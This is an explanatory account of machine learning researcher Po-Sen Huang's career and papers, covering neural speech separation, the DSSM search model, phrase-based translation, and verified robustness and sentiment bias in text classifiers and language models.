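# Po-Sen Huang's research career, from speech separation to language model safety

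## Education, employers and doctoral work on separating voices

Po-Sen Huang is a machine learning researcher whose work ranges from speech processing to the safety of language models. He received his doctorate from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) in 2015 and then worked at Clarifai, a New York image-recognition company, Microsoft Research, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His papers cover separating the voices in a recording, matching search queries to web pages, machine translation, and bias and toxicity in generated text. He is also a co-author of AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that uses language models to search for better algorithms.

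### Career

Huang earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from National Taiwan University in 2008. He then earned a master's degree in 2010 and a Ph.D. in 2015 from UIUC, both in electrical and computer engineering. The dates come from the author's note in Huang, Kim and colleagues (2015), *Joint Optimization of Masks and Deep Recurrent Neural Networks for Monaural Source Separation*, the main journal paper of his doctorate. His adviser was Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, a speech researcher. Their first joint papers, listed under 2011 on the *Po-Sen Huang* page of the computer science bibliography dblp, were about detecting people at border crossings with several kinds of sensor and using video to help a computer recognise sounds.

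The thesis, Huang (2015), *Shallow and deep learning for audio and natural language processing*, is dated 23 April 2015. Hasegawa-Johnson chaired the committee, whose other members were Thomas Huang, Paris Smaragdis and Maxim Raginsky. The thesis covers two families of flexible models, deep neural networks and kernel machines. Po-Sen Huang applied the networks to separating sounds and to web search, where he built the deep structured semantic model with Microsoft researchers. He also looked for ways to make kernel machines practical on large datasets. In 2014 he won UIUC's Yi-Min Wang and Pi-Yu Chung Endowed Research Award and two student grants at that year's main conference on speech and signal processing, one from the hearing-aid maker Starkey and one from IBM Research.

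By August 2015, when the journal paper came out, he had a second affiliation, Clarifai. Huang's own web page lists Clarifai before Microsoft Research and still describes him as a Microsoft researcher, with no later employer. He had probably joined Microsoft by 2016 and DeepMind by 2019, but these dates are less certain because dblp doesn't list affiliations and they have to be inferred mainly from his co-authors. In 2016 he was publishing with Jianfeng Gao, Xiaodong He and Li Deng of Microsoft, which suggests but doesn't prove that he worked there, since he had already written with all three as a student. In 2019 his co-authors changed to Pushmeet Kohli and others at DeepMind, and a 2020 translation paper has DeepMind in its title.

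Huang's last documented affiliation is Google DeepMind, where *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) lists him on 16 May 2025. Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (7 May 2026) names him among the people who developed the system but does not give his employer at that time.

Other people share Huang's name. The dblp page for Po-Sen Huang also lists papers on nursing education, editorials for the journal *Library Hi Tech* and work on laser scanners, none of which shares co-authors with the research described here.

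### Neural networks and related terms

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. To train the network, a computer calculates the loss for each example, a number measuring how wrong the network's output is, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

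Huang's later work also involves vector representations and language models. A vector representation is a list of numbers that stands for a word, query or document, and similar items have similar lists. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, so it can write by predicting one piece after another.

### One microphone, two sources

Source separation means recovering the individual sounds from a recording in which they overlap. With a single microphone, the problem has no unique answer, because any sound could be the first voice if the second is whatever remains, so a method needs knowledge of what voices and instruments sound like.

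In 2012 Huang, Hasegawa-Johnson, Smaragdis and Scott Deeann Chen supplied that knowledge by assuming that musical accompaniment repeats itself, so a few patterns can account for most of it, while a singing voice occupies scattered spots in time and pitch. They used robust principal component analysis, a statistical technique that splits a table of numbers into a repetitive part and a scattered part, to roughly separate the voice from the accompaniment without learning from any examples. The assumption does not always hold, because drum hits can also be scattered, as Huang, Kim and colleagues acknowledged in *Singing-Voice Separation From Monaural Recordings Using Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014).

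The usual alternative that did learn from examples was non-negative matrix factorization, which learns a set of typical spectra for each speaker and represents a mixture as a weighted sum of them. Huang and his colleagues thought the relation between a mixture and its parts was too complicated for a linear method, so from 2014 on they trained neural networks instead. His main collaborator was Minje Kim, a doctoral student in computer science at UIUC, and Smaragdis and Hasegawa-Johnson were the senior authors.

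### How the network splits a mixture

The input is a spectrogram, a grid of time against pitch in which each cell holds the strength, or magnitude, of the sound at that time and pitch. For the singing experiments, the computer took audio with 16,000 samples a second, cut it into overlapping slices of 1,024 samples (64 milliseconds) and turned each slice into 513 magnitudes. It saved the phase, the position of each wave within its cycle, for use at the end.

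The network takes in one slice at a time together with the slice on either side. Three hidden layers of 1,000 units follow. The network is recurrent, which means that at least one of these layers also receives its own output from the previous slice:

h(t) = φ( U h(t−1) + W x(t) )

Here x(t) is the input from the layer below at time t, h(t) is the layer's output, W and U are weight matrices, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Setting U to zero removes the memory and leaves an ordinary network. Huang and his co-authors tried adding memory to the first, second and third layers separately, and to all of them together.

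Out of the last hidden layer come two estimates for every cell, one for each source. Nothing yet forces these to agree with the recording: they could add up to twice the sound that was there. Other researchers had dealt with this after training, by using the estimates to compute a time-frequency mask, a set of fractions saying how much of each cell belongs to one source. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning for Monaural Speech Separation*, made the mask the final layer of the network itself. If a and b are the sizes of the two estimates in a cell, and z is the magnitude of the mixture there, then

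m = a / (a + b), first source = m × z, second source = (1 − m) × z

Suppose the estimates are 3 and 1 and the mixture is 8. The mask is 3/4, so the sources come out as 6 and 2, which add up to 8. The raw estimates were half as large as they should have been, but this made no difference because the mask depends only on their ratio.

This is why the position of the mask matters. The masking layer has no weights of its own, but the loss now comes after it, so training adjusts all the layers below to get the proportion right. A network trained without the mask has to match absolute levels as well. The rule that the sources' magnitudes add up to the mixture's is an approximation, because two sound waves can partly cancel. An inverse transform then turns each masked grid back into sound, using the phase of the mixture for both sources.

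### The loss, and the trade it makes

The plain loss is the squared difference between each output and the true source. It has a drawback when two voices are alike. If a sound could belong to either, the cautious answer is to give part of it to both, and each voice then leaks into the other. Huang and his colleagues added two terms to discourage this. With y₁ and y₂ for the true sources and s₁ and s₂ for the network's outputs, the loss in the journal paper is

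J = ½ Σ ( |y₁ − s₁|² + |y₂ − s₂|² − γ |y₁ − s₂|² − γ |y₂ − s₁|² )

summed over time. The first two terms are the ordinary error. The last two have a minus sign, so the loss also falls as each output moves away from the *wrong* source. The constant γ sets how much this counts. Huang and colleagues also derive the formula from probabilities, by comparing how likely the training data are under the correct pairing of outputs and voices with how likely they are when the two voices change places.

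Suppose the true values of the two sources in one cell are 6 and 2, and γ is 0.1. The ordinary error is smallest when the outputs are exactly 6 and 2, but the extra terms move the minimum of the full loss to about 6.44 and 1.56. Overestimating the stronger source and underestimating the weaker one cuts leakage where the unwanted voice is the weaker one. It also makes the outputs slightly wrong by design, which may be the source of the artifacts, sounds belonging to neither voice, that Huang and his co-authors expected as a trade-off. In their speech experiments, they found that γ had to stay between 0.01 and 0.1 to reduce leakage without making other aspects of the separation worse.

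### What the tests found

The first test, in the 2014 speech paper, was tiny. Huang and colleagues trained the system on eight sentences from one man and eight from one woman, taken from TIMIT, a standard collection of read English sentences. TIMIT has ten sentences per speaker, and they used one more from each for tuning, which leaves one test sentence per person. They reported 3.8 to 4.9 decibels less interference than with factorization (ten decibels is a factor of ten in power). Training the mask along with the network improved the results a lot, but recurrence made almost no difference.

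For the journal paper, Huang and his colleagues used a different speech collection, with sixty sentences from each of four speakers, and tested pairs of speakers of the same sex. These pairs are harder to separate because the voices share a frequency range, and factorization did badly on them. The network's advantage in overall quality was greatest for two women, at around 5 decibels.

The singing test is the most informative because it was larger and other groups had used the same division of the data. It used MIR-1K, a set of a thousand clips, each 4 to 13 seconds long, from Chinese karaoke songs performed by amateurs. Voice and accompaniment are on separate channels, so the separated output can be compared with the originals. Huang and his colleagues used 175 clips by two singers for training and development and 825 clips by 17 other singers for testing, mixing voice and music at equal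 energy. Their main measure, GNSDR, is the average improvement in overall quality over the unprocessed mixture, in decibels, weighted by clip length. The table shows GNSDR alongside measures of freedom from interference and from artifacts. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | GNSDR | Freedom from interference | Freedom from artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's 2012 method, no training | 3.15 | 4.43 | 11.09 |
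| Best earlier method | 4.97 | 7.66 | 10.03 |
| Ordinary network, voice as the only output | 5.64 | 8.87 | 9.73 |
| Ordinary network, both sources as outputs | 6.44 | 9.08 | 11.26 |
| The same, with the mask inside the network | 6.93 | 10.99 | 10.15 |
| The same, with memory at the second layer | 7.27 | 11.98 | 9.99 |
| The same, with the discriminative loss | 7.45 | 13.08 | 9.68 |

The full system beat the best earlier method, developed by Sprechmann, Bronstein and Sapiro, by 2.48 decibels. The comparison was fair because they supplied their trained model for it. The gap to Huang's own 2012 method was larger, but that method used no training examples.

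The middle rows show where the gain came from. An ordinary network that estimates only the voice was 0.67 decibels ahead of the older work. Training it to estimate the accompaniment as well added 0.80, the biggest single step. The two ideas in the journal paper's title, the jointly trained mask and the recurrent network, added 0.49 and 0.34, and the discriminative loss added another 0.18. That loss had a larger effect on interference, which improved by 1.10 decibels, while artifacts got worse by 0.31, much as its design would suggest.

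A simpler technique mattered about as much as any of these. Huang and colleagues made extra training examples by shifting the singing in time against the music, so that the same voice was paired with different accompaniment. Without these examples, the score of the ordinary network with the mask fell from 6.93 to 6.30. The added variety evidently helped because the training data had only two singers.

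For the journal paper, Huang and colleagues also tested the method on unfamiliar speakers and noise. They mixed a hundred TIMIT utterances by ten speakers with recorded noise and trained the network to remove it. The training noise came from an airport, a train, a subway and babbling voices. Quality fell slightly with new speakers, more with a new kind of noise (a drill), and most with both together. Factorization also did worse in these conditions, and the network mostly outperformed it, but factorization did best when the noise was faint, with speech 20 decibels above it. Recurrence, which gives the network memory, brought no clear benefit in this task, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the singing and two-voice tests.

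As a next step, Huang, Kim and colleagues proposed using long short-term memory networks, a kind of recurrent network that holds information for longer. Their project page, *Deep Learning For Monaural Source Separation*, lists the journal paper as the winner of a 2020 Best Paper Award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society.

### Kernel machines and random features

The "shallow" half of the thesis title refers to kernel machines. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two examples, and a kernel machine predicts by comparing a new example with those it has stored from training. Training has a single best solution that a computer can find reliably, which is not true of deep networks. But comparing every training example with every other takes a trillion similarities for a million slices of speech. Random features avoid these comparisons. The computer draws many random pairs of a direction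 w and a shift b, then represents each example x as a vector of the values cos(w·x + b), one for each pair. For many common kernels, the scaled dot product of two such vectors approximates the original similarity, and the approximation improves as the vectors get longer. A simple linear model that uses these vectors can then stand in for the kernel machine.

Speech, however, needs a great many random features. Huang worked on this problem with Haim Avron, Tara Sainath, Vikas Sindhwani and Bhuvana Ramabhadran, then at IBM, and in 2014 they published "Kernel methods match Deep Neural Networks on TIMIT". In his thesis, Huang writes that they used a solver that spread the work over many processors, ensembles that combined several models, and layered versions of the kernel machine. The claim was bold at a time when deep networks were taking over speech recognition, but TIMIT is a small collection.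 *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* (2017) lists the paper among a few earlier efforts that were "limited in scope". Its experiments covered Cantonese, Bengali and fifty hours of broadcast news as well as TIMIT, and the kernel models performed about as well as ordinary deep networks on all four.

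## Web search and translation research with Microsoft

Huang began working with Microsoft while he was a doctoral student. According to dblp, he published three papers with Li Deng of Microsoft Research in 2013. One was about random features and another was about speech recognition. The third introduced the deep structured semantic model (DSSM), a neural network that matches search queries to web pages. His translation research came later, when he was on Microsoft's staff.

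### Matching queries to web pages

DSSM first appeared in Huang, He and colleagues (2013), *Learning Deep Structured Semantic Models for Web Search using Clickthrough Data*. Huang, the first of six authors, gives UIUC as his affiliation. The other five, Xiaodong He, Jianfeng Gao, Li Deng, Alex Acero and Larry Heck, were at Microsoft Research. Huang did the work as an intern there, according to a footnote on the slides that Huang, He and colleagues (2013) presented that October.

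Search engines at the time found pages mainly by matching words in the query to words on the page, which fails when the two use different words for the same thing. Researchers had tried to address this with latent semantic analysis, which uses linear algebra to compress a table of word counts so that words found in similar contexts end up close together. In 2007 Salakhutdinov and Hinton replaced the linear algebra with a deep autoencoder, a network trained to compress a document into a short vector and rebuild the document from it. Both methods learn only from documents, without data on what searchers want, and the autoencoder could handle only the 2,000 most common words. Huang and his co-authors instead trained their network on clickthrough data, which are search logs that record which results people clicked for each query.

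### Word hashing

Huang and colleagues broke words into overlapping groups of three letters, or trigrams, a technique they called word hashing. They added a # at each end of "good" to mark where the word starts and stops, then cut it into #go, goo, ood and od#. The network receives a count of how often each trigram occurs in the query or page title. This avoids having one input for every word in the vocabulary, which would take 150 million weights to connect 500,000 words to 300 units in the next layer.

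A vocabulary of 500,000 words has only 30,621 different trigrams, about a sixteenth as many. Different words can have the same trigrams, but this happened only 22 times. One example in the slides is "bananna" and "bannana", where the collision does no harm because both are misspellings of the same word. Letter pairs would have cut the input to 1,607 but caused 1,192 collisions.

Trigrams also help with words that never occurred in training. One test query was "motocycle loans", and seven of the nine trigrams in "motocycle" also occur in "motorcycle".

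### Scoring a page and learning from clicks

After the trigram counts come two layers of 300 units and an output layer of 128. Each unit applies the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The result is a vector representation of 128 numbers. The same network processes queries and titles, and the score of a page is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's:

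R(Q, D) = (y_Q · y_D) / (|y_Q| |y_D|)

Here y_Q is the vector of the query Q and y_D is the vector of the page D. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

For training, the computer takes a query, a page that someone clicked (D⁺) and four random pages that nobody clicked. A softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities, gives the probability of the clicked page, and the loss is small when that probability is high:

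P(D⁺ | Q) = exp(γ R(Q, D⁺)) / Σ exp(γ R(Q, D))

loss = −Σ log P(D⁺ | Q)

The first sum runs over the five pages and the second over all pairs of a query and a clicked page. Reducing the loss moves the query's vector towards the clicked page's vector and away from the other four.

The constant γ matters because a cosine can't exceed 1. If γ were 1, the clicked page would get a probability of only 65% even with the best possible scores, 1 for the clicked page and −1 for each of four others. If γ is 10, a clicked page with a cosine of 0.6 gets 93% against four pages at 0.2. Huang and colleagues chose γ by trying values on data held back from training.

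They trained the network on about 100 million pairs of queries and clicked titles, taken from a year of a commercial search engine's logs.

### What the search test found

The test set had 16,510 queries with about 15 pages each, and people had graded every page from 0 to 4 for relevance. The models ranked the pages by title alone. Huang and colleagues treated these pages as new or rarely visited, with no clicks, so DSSM had to apply what it had learned from popular pages.

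They measured the rankings by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG adds up credit for the relevance of the top pages, with less credit for lower positions, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. A perfect ranking scores 1. NDCG@1 covers only the top-ranked page, and NDCG@10 covers the top ten.

| Method | NDCG@1 | NDCG@3 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard word-matching formula | 0.308 | 0.373 | 0.455 |
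| TF-IDF, word matching that gives rare words more weight | 0.319 | 0.382 | 0.462 |
| Latent semantic analysis | 0.298 | 0.372 | 0.455 |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.310 | 0.377 | 0.459 |
| Word translation model, trained on clicks | 0.332 | 0.400 | 0.478 |
| Bilingual topic model, trained on clicks | 0.337 | 0.403 | 0.480 |
| DSSM without word hashing | 0.342 | 0.410 | 0.486 |
| DSSM with word hashing and one linear layer | 0.357 | 0.422 | 0.495 |
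| Full DSSM | 0.362 | 0.425 | 0.498 |

Huang and colleagues write that DSSM beat all its competitors by 2.5 to 4.3% at rank 1. It led the bilingual topic model, the best of the older methods, by 2.5 percentage points and TF-IDF by 4.3. It led BM25 and latent semantic analysis by more than 4.3 points.

Training on clicks made the biggest difference, raising the score by 0.032 over the autoencoder with the same design and 40,000-word vocabulary. Word hashing, which made the 500,000-word vocabulary practical, added another 0.02. The depth of the network contributed least, because a single linear layer on top of word hashing already scored 0.357 and the extra layers added only 0.005.

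DSSM did as well as TF-IDF at rank 1 on most queries, better on 1,985 and worse on 1,077. For example, it correctly matched "citibank" to a page called "citi com" and "ccra" to the Canada Revenue Agency. When it was wrong, it tended to return pages on a related subject, such as "bbc academy" for "bbc television", or advice on writing a cover letter for someone who had asked how to address one.

### Word order and clicks

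DSSM adds up the trigrams of all the words in a text, so it doesn't account for word order. A Microsoft team that included three of Huang's co-authors set out to fix this in *A Latent Semantic Model with Convolutional-Pooling Structure for Information Retrieval* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2014). Their example was "office", which means software in one page title and a workplace in another. Their network processes three words at a time and keeps the highest value for each feature. It gave "microsoft office software" a cosine similarity of 0.541 with "download office excel" but 0.331 with "apartment office hours".

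The training data have a different weakness. Huang and colleagues assumed that a clicked page was at least partly relevant, but people also click on a page because it is near the top or has a tempting title. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* that correcting for such bias has become a research subject of its own. They also write that random wrong answers are usually too easy to teach a model much. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference when they chose the unclicked pages in other ways, but they tested this only in a pilot study.

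### What remains in current search systems

Xu and colleagues treat DSSM as an early example of a design now called the bi-encoder or two-tower model, which turns queries and documents into vectors separately and then compares them. This saves a lot of computation because a search engine can compute the vectors of all its documents in advance. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) credits DSSM with introducing shared representations learned from clicks.

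The Uber Eats search system is a recent example. *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on several hundred million pairs from the company's logs, each made up of a customer's search and a result they then clicked on or put in the basket. The system compares vectors by cosine, and its first stage of training uses a softmax much like DSSM's. It divides the cosine by 0.07, which is the same as setting γ to about 14. The wrong answers are the results for other queries in the same batch, so with batches of 512, each query has hundreds of them instead of four. Google's Gemini Embedding, a general-purpose model for turning text into vectors, uses the same kind of loss (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini Embedding*).

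The part that turns text into a vector has changed completely. DSSM had about 9 million weights, which started at random values. The Uber system uses two copies of a language model with 1.5 billion weights, one for queries and one for documents. The model was already trained on a huge amount of text before Uber trained it further. The newer systems don't use letter trigrams, and their vectors are longer, with up to 1,536 numbers at Uber and 3,072 in Gemini Embedding.

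Huang and colleagues used the design to rank about 15 pages per query, but current systems also use it for harder jobs, such as Uber's search through billions of candidates. At that scale, representing each item as a single vector becomes a limitation. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show that vectors of a given length can produce only a limited number of different sets of top-ranked documents, whatever the query. They built a test from very simple queries, and even the best models failed it. Better training cannot remove this limit, which also applies to DSSM's 128-number vectors.

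### Translating by phrases

By September 2016 Huang was at Microsoft Research, according to the affiliation given in *ReasoNet* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2016). His main first-author project there was a translation system that generates text phrase by phrase.

Before neural networks, the best translation programs worked with phrases and consistently did better than those that worked word by word. Neural systems instead wrote one word at a time and used attention, a calculation that weighs every word of the source sentence before each new word of the translation. In *Towards Neural Phrase-based Machine Translation* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2017), Po-Sen Huang and his co-authors brought phrases back without attention. Chong Wang, Dengyong Zhou and Li Deng worked on it at Microsoft, where Sitao Huang of UIUC was an intern. Po-Sen Huang's GitHub account hosts the code.

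The system grew out of *Sequence Modeling via Segmentations* (2017), which has Chong Wang as first author and Huang as third of six. In that model every position in the input produces a segment of the output, which may be one word, several words or nothing at all. Joined in order, the segments make up the whole output. Nobody tells the model where one phrase ends and the next begins, so it has to consider every possible division. Suppose the input is the German "danke allen" and the output is "thank you all". Three words can be divided between two positions in four ways:

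| "danke" produces | "allen" produces |
|---|---|
| thank you all | nothing |
| thank you | all |
| thank | you all |
| nothing | thank you all |

The probability of a division is the product of the probabilities of its segments, and the probability of the translation is the sum over all divisions:

p(y | x) = Σ p(a₁ | x₁) × p(a₂ | x₂) × …

Here x₁ and x₂ are the input positions, and a₁ and a₂ are the segments they produce. A small recurrent network calculates the probability of each segment word by word, up to an end-of-segment mark. Training raises the total, so probability shifts towards the divisions that work best across many sentences.

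The number of divisions grows very quickly. Twenty words can be split among twenty positions in about 69 billion ways, but they contain only 210 different runs of consecutive words. Dynamic programming, a method that saves partial results and reuses them, takes advantage of this. Let A(t, j) be the probability that the first t positions have produced exactly the first j words. Then

A(t, j) = Σ A(t−1, i) × p(words i+1 to j | x_t), for i from 0 to j

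In the example, A(2, 3) has four terms, one for each row of the table. The computer fills in A one position at a time, without listing the divisions. It also saves time by limiting segments to six or seven words.

The model assumes that input and output come in the same order. Chong Wang and his co-authors had tested it on speech recognition, where this is true, but in translation a German verb may come at the end of a clause and its English equivalent near the beginning. Huang and colleagues therefore added a layer that reorders the input locally. At each position, the layer takes a window of seven words, calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for each, and outputs the weighted sum of their vectors. If the third word has the highest weight at position two and the second word has the highest weight at position three, the two words in effect swap places. Longer moves depend on the recurrent layers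 that follow, which process the whole sentence in both directions.

### Translation results and what came next

Huang and colleagues used translated TED talks, with about 153,000 training sentences for German and English and 133,000 for English and Vietnamese. They measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human one, with a penalty if it is too short. The attention model in the table is a standard neural system, which Huang and colleagues tuned themselves for German and English. All the scores are for translations produced by beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step.

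| Direction | Attention model | Phrase model | Phrase model with a separate word-sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 27.61 | 29.92 | 30.08 |
| English to German | 22.59 | 25.08 | 25.36 |
| English to Vietnamese | 26.10 | 27.69 | 28.07 |

The best earlier score for German to English was 28.53, from a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Most of the gain seems to come from the phrases, since the phrase model still scored 29.28 without the reordering layer, and adding that layer to the attention model made it slightly worse. But the phrases averaged only about one and a half words, so the system still translated many words one at a time.

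Speed was the main problem. Training on the small German set took two to three days on four graphics processors. Huang and colleagues had no results on the larger collections that translation researchers normally used, because they expected training on those to take weeks.

By then the Transformer, a network built mainly from attention and published in 2017, was a better alternative. It scored 32.30 on the German-to-English test and 30.74 on the Vietnamese one, according to *Neural Phrase-to-Phrase Machine Translation* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, November 2018), a follow-up that Huang co-authored; by then he was at DeepMind. Their Transformer had more layers than Huang's phrase model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of phrases. Feng and colleagues also added attention over phrases in the source sentence, which cut training on one graphics processor from 24 hours to 2 and raised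 the scores to 31.70 and 30.60, slightly below the Transformer's.

The new phrase model did outperform the other system when both could look up rare words in a dictionary. Feng and colleagues tested this by hiding all the words that were rare in the training data. With the most words hidden, the phrase model scored 26.61 against 26.01 when translating from German, and 26.31 against 25.02 when translating into Vietnamese.

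Large language models came next. The 2024 report on WMT, an annual translation competition, is titled "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet" (cited in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). BLEU has also lost standing. The 2022 WMT report on ways of scoring translations has "Stop using BLEU" in its title (cited in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, 2026).

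### Other work at Microsoft

Huang worked on ReasoNet with Yelong Shen, Jianfeng Gao and Weizhu Chen. It answers questions about a text and learns by reinforcement when it has read enough to stop. *M-Walk* (2018), also with Shen and Gao, follows links through a network of facts to the one that answers a query, using tree search to try routes. Huang was first author of *Natural Language to Structured Query Generation via Meta-Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), on turning questions into database queries. Treating each example as a separate small learning task raised accuracy by 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

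## Testing language models for robustness, bias and toxicity

At DeepMind, much of Huang's work shifted from building language systems to studying how they fail. Three papers from 2019 to 2021 cover typos that change a classifier's answer, generated text whose tone depends on a person's job or country, and toxic language. Pushmeet Kohli and Johannes Welbl co-authored all three. The largest model in any of these papers had 1.5 billion parameters, so the results are now of historical interest.

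### Why failed attacks prove little

Huang was first author, with Stanforth and six others, of *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), which studied neural networks that sort text into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The team wanted verified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set can alter a model's answer. One set contained every version of a text with up to a given number of typos, each replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. The other contained synonym swaps.

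Researchers usually test robustness with an attack, a program that searches for a change to the input that flips the model's answer. If the attack fails, a better search might still succeed. Huang and his co-authors tested a classifier on the negative review "you've seen them a million times", allowing one possible replacement for each of its 26 letters. That makes 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 altogether. HotFlip, a standard attack, found none that changed the classifier's answer, but checking every version showed that replacing "seen" with "sern" made the classifier label the review positive.

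Checking everything soon becomes impractical. One review in the test set had 1,436,026 versions with up to three typos.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation avoids the search by carrying lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) had shown in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that it worked well for images. Four of them, Sven Gowal, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Robert Stanforth and Kohli, then joined Huang to apply it to text.

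Suppose a linear layer computes y = Wx + b and each input lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The output limits, in the form that *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives, are

lower limit of y = W⁺ l + W⁻ u + b

upper limit of y = W⁺ u + W⁻ l + b

Here W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A positive weight makes the output smallest when its input is smallest, and a negative weight makes it smallest when its input is largest. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a and b both between 0 and 1, its lowest value is 2×0 − 1 = −1 and its highest is 2×1 − 0 = 2. The next step, a ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero, so the limits become 0 and 2.

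The method ends with a lower and an upper limit on the score of each class. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all the others, no input in the set can change the model's answer. If the limits overlap, the method can't determine whether the model is robust.

Text needed one extra idea. For an image, every pixel can vary a little at once, so an interval for each pixel describes the possible changes well. Intervals wide enough for any typo in a sentence would also allow every letter to change at the same time. Huang and colleagues therefore started from the versions with a single substitution. If x is the vector for the original sentence and p is the vector for one of these versions, they moved p further away in the same direction:

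z = x + δ (p − x)

where δ is the number of substitutions allowed. A sentence with three typos is exactly the average of three such stretched points, so the region between the points and the original contains every sentence with up to δ changes. For the example above, the computer passes 27 points through the first layer instead of 2,951 sentences. It takes the lowest and highest value of each unit and continues with intervals from there.

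The limits are usually too wide to be useful unless the network has learned to keep them narrow. Huang and colleagues trained theirs with

loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss

The worst-case loss uses the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for the others. The researchers began with κ at 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually reduced it to 0.25.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

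The tests used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and news stories in four categories from AG News. In the table, "under attack" is the percentage of texts that the model classified correctly after HotFlip altered them. "Verified" is the percentage it classified correctly in every allowed version, which Huang and colleagues found by exhaustive search. Adversarial training adds successful attacks to the training data.

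| Test | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, up to 3 typos | Standard | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| | Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Reviews, up to 3 synonyms | Standard | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| | Interval bounds | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| News, up to 2 typos | Standard | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
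| | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| | Interval bounds | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

The first test shows why verification is needed. Adversarial training seemed effective, with 74.9% accuracy under attack, but exhaustive search reduced that figure to 25.8%. Adding random typos to the training data gave a verified accuracy of only 13.7%. Training with interval bounds raised verified accuracy to 73.1% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points.

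For synonyms, the method gained only 1.9 points over adversarial training and lost 3.3 points of ordinary accuracy. No review had more than 5,136 synonym versions, so there were fewer for the attack to miss. The guarantee also covers only the listed changes, not paraphrases or added sentences.

Huang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to verify neural networks for language. Jia and colleagues separately published similar work on synonyms at about the same time. In a follow-up, *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (2020), Welbl, Huang and colleagues checked whether deleting words ever makes a model more confident. They could prove that it never does for 18.4% of test examples, compared with 2.8% under standard training.

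### Deeper networks and current language models

The networks in these tests had only a few layers. The limits get looser with depth because interval arithmetic ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose one unit outputs ReLU(2a − b) and another outputs 2a, again with a and b between 0 and 1. Both outputs lie between 0 and 2, so the method puts their difference between −2 and 2. The difference actually lies between −1 and 0, because both units use the same a. The next layer then starts from an interval four times too wide and adds more error.

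Interval bounds are still at the core of all the recent leading methods for training networks with guarantees, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Language models are much harder to verify, because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write that verification of such networks "still remains at a very early stage". They tested their method on small sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT, a compact language model.

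Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, explains part of the difficulty. Finding the exact worst case for a single attention head, one of the many units in an attention layer, is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. If the possible changes are a list of word substitutions, as in Huang's work, the worst case for one head is easy to compute. But heads in later layers receive mixtures of earlier outputs instead of words from a list. On GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, Ataei's approximate bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of standard methods, but they cover one head at a time.

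Sampling can handle larger models than interval bounds can. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies ChatGPT-3.5 against word substitutions by running 1,000 altered versions of each input. Guarantees from sampling are statistical, so unlike interval bounds, they have a small chance of being wrong.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), a paper on tampered training data, calls guarantees designed for classifiers inadequate for text generation. This is because a classifier gives one answer, while each word a language model writes affects all the later ones. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), most defences for language models have no provable guarantee, although verifying individual properties of models with billions of weights may become feasible.

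### Measuring bias by changing one word

In the second paper, *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019), Huang, Zhang and colleagues changed one detail of a prompt and compared the tone of the text the model generated. Huang shared first authorship with Huan Zhang, an intern from the University of California, Los Angeles, and was the corresponding author. The paper was published at a conference in 2020.

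Huang and his colleagues wrote ten templates each for countries, occupations and names, and filled them with 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names, half male and half female. One completed prompt was "My friend is a baker, and we". The language model generated 1,000 continuations of each prompt, and a sentiment classifier scored them from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). GPT-2's continuations scored higher for bakers than for accountants.

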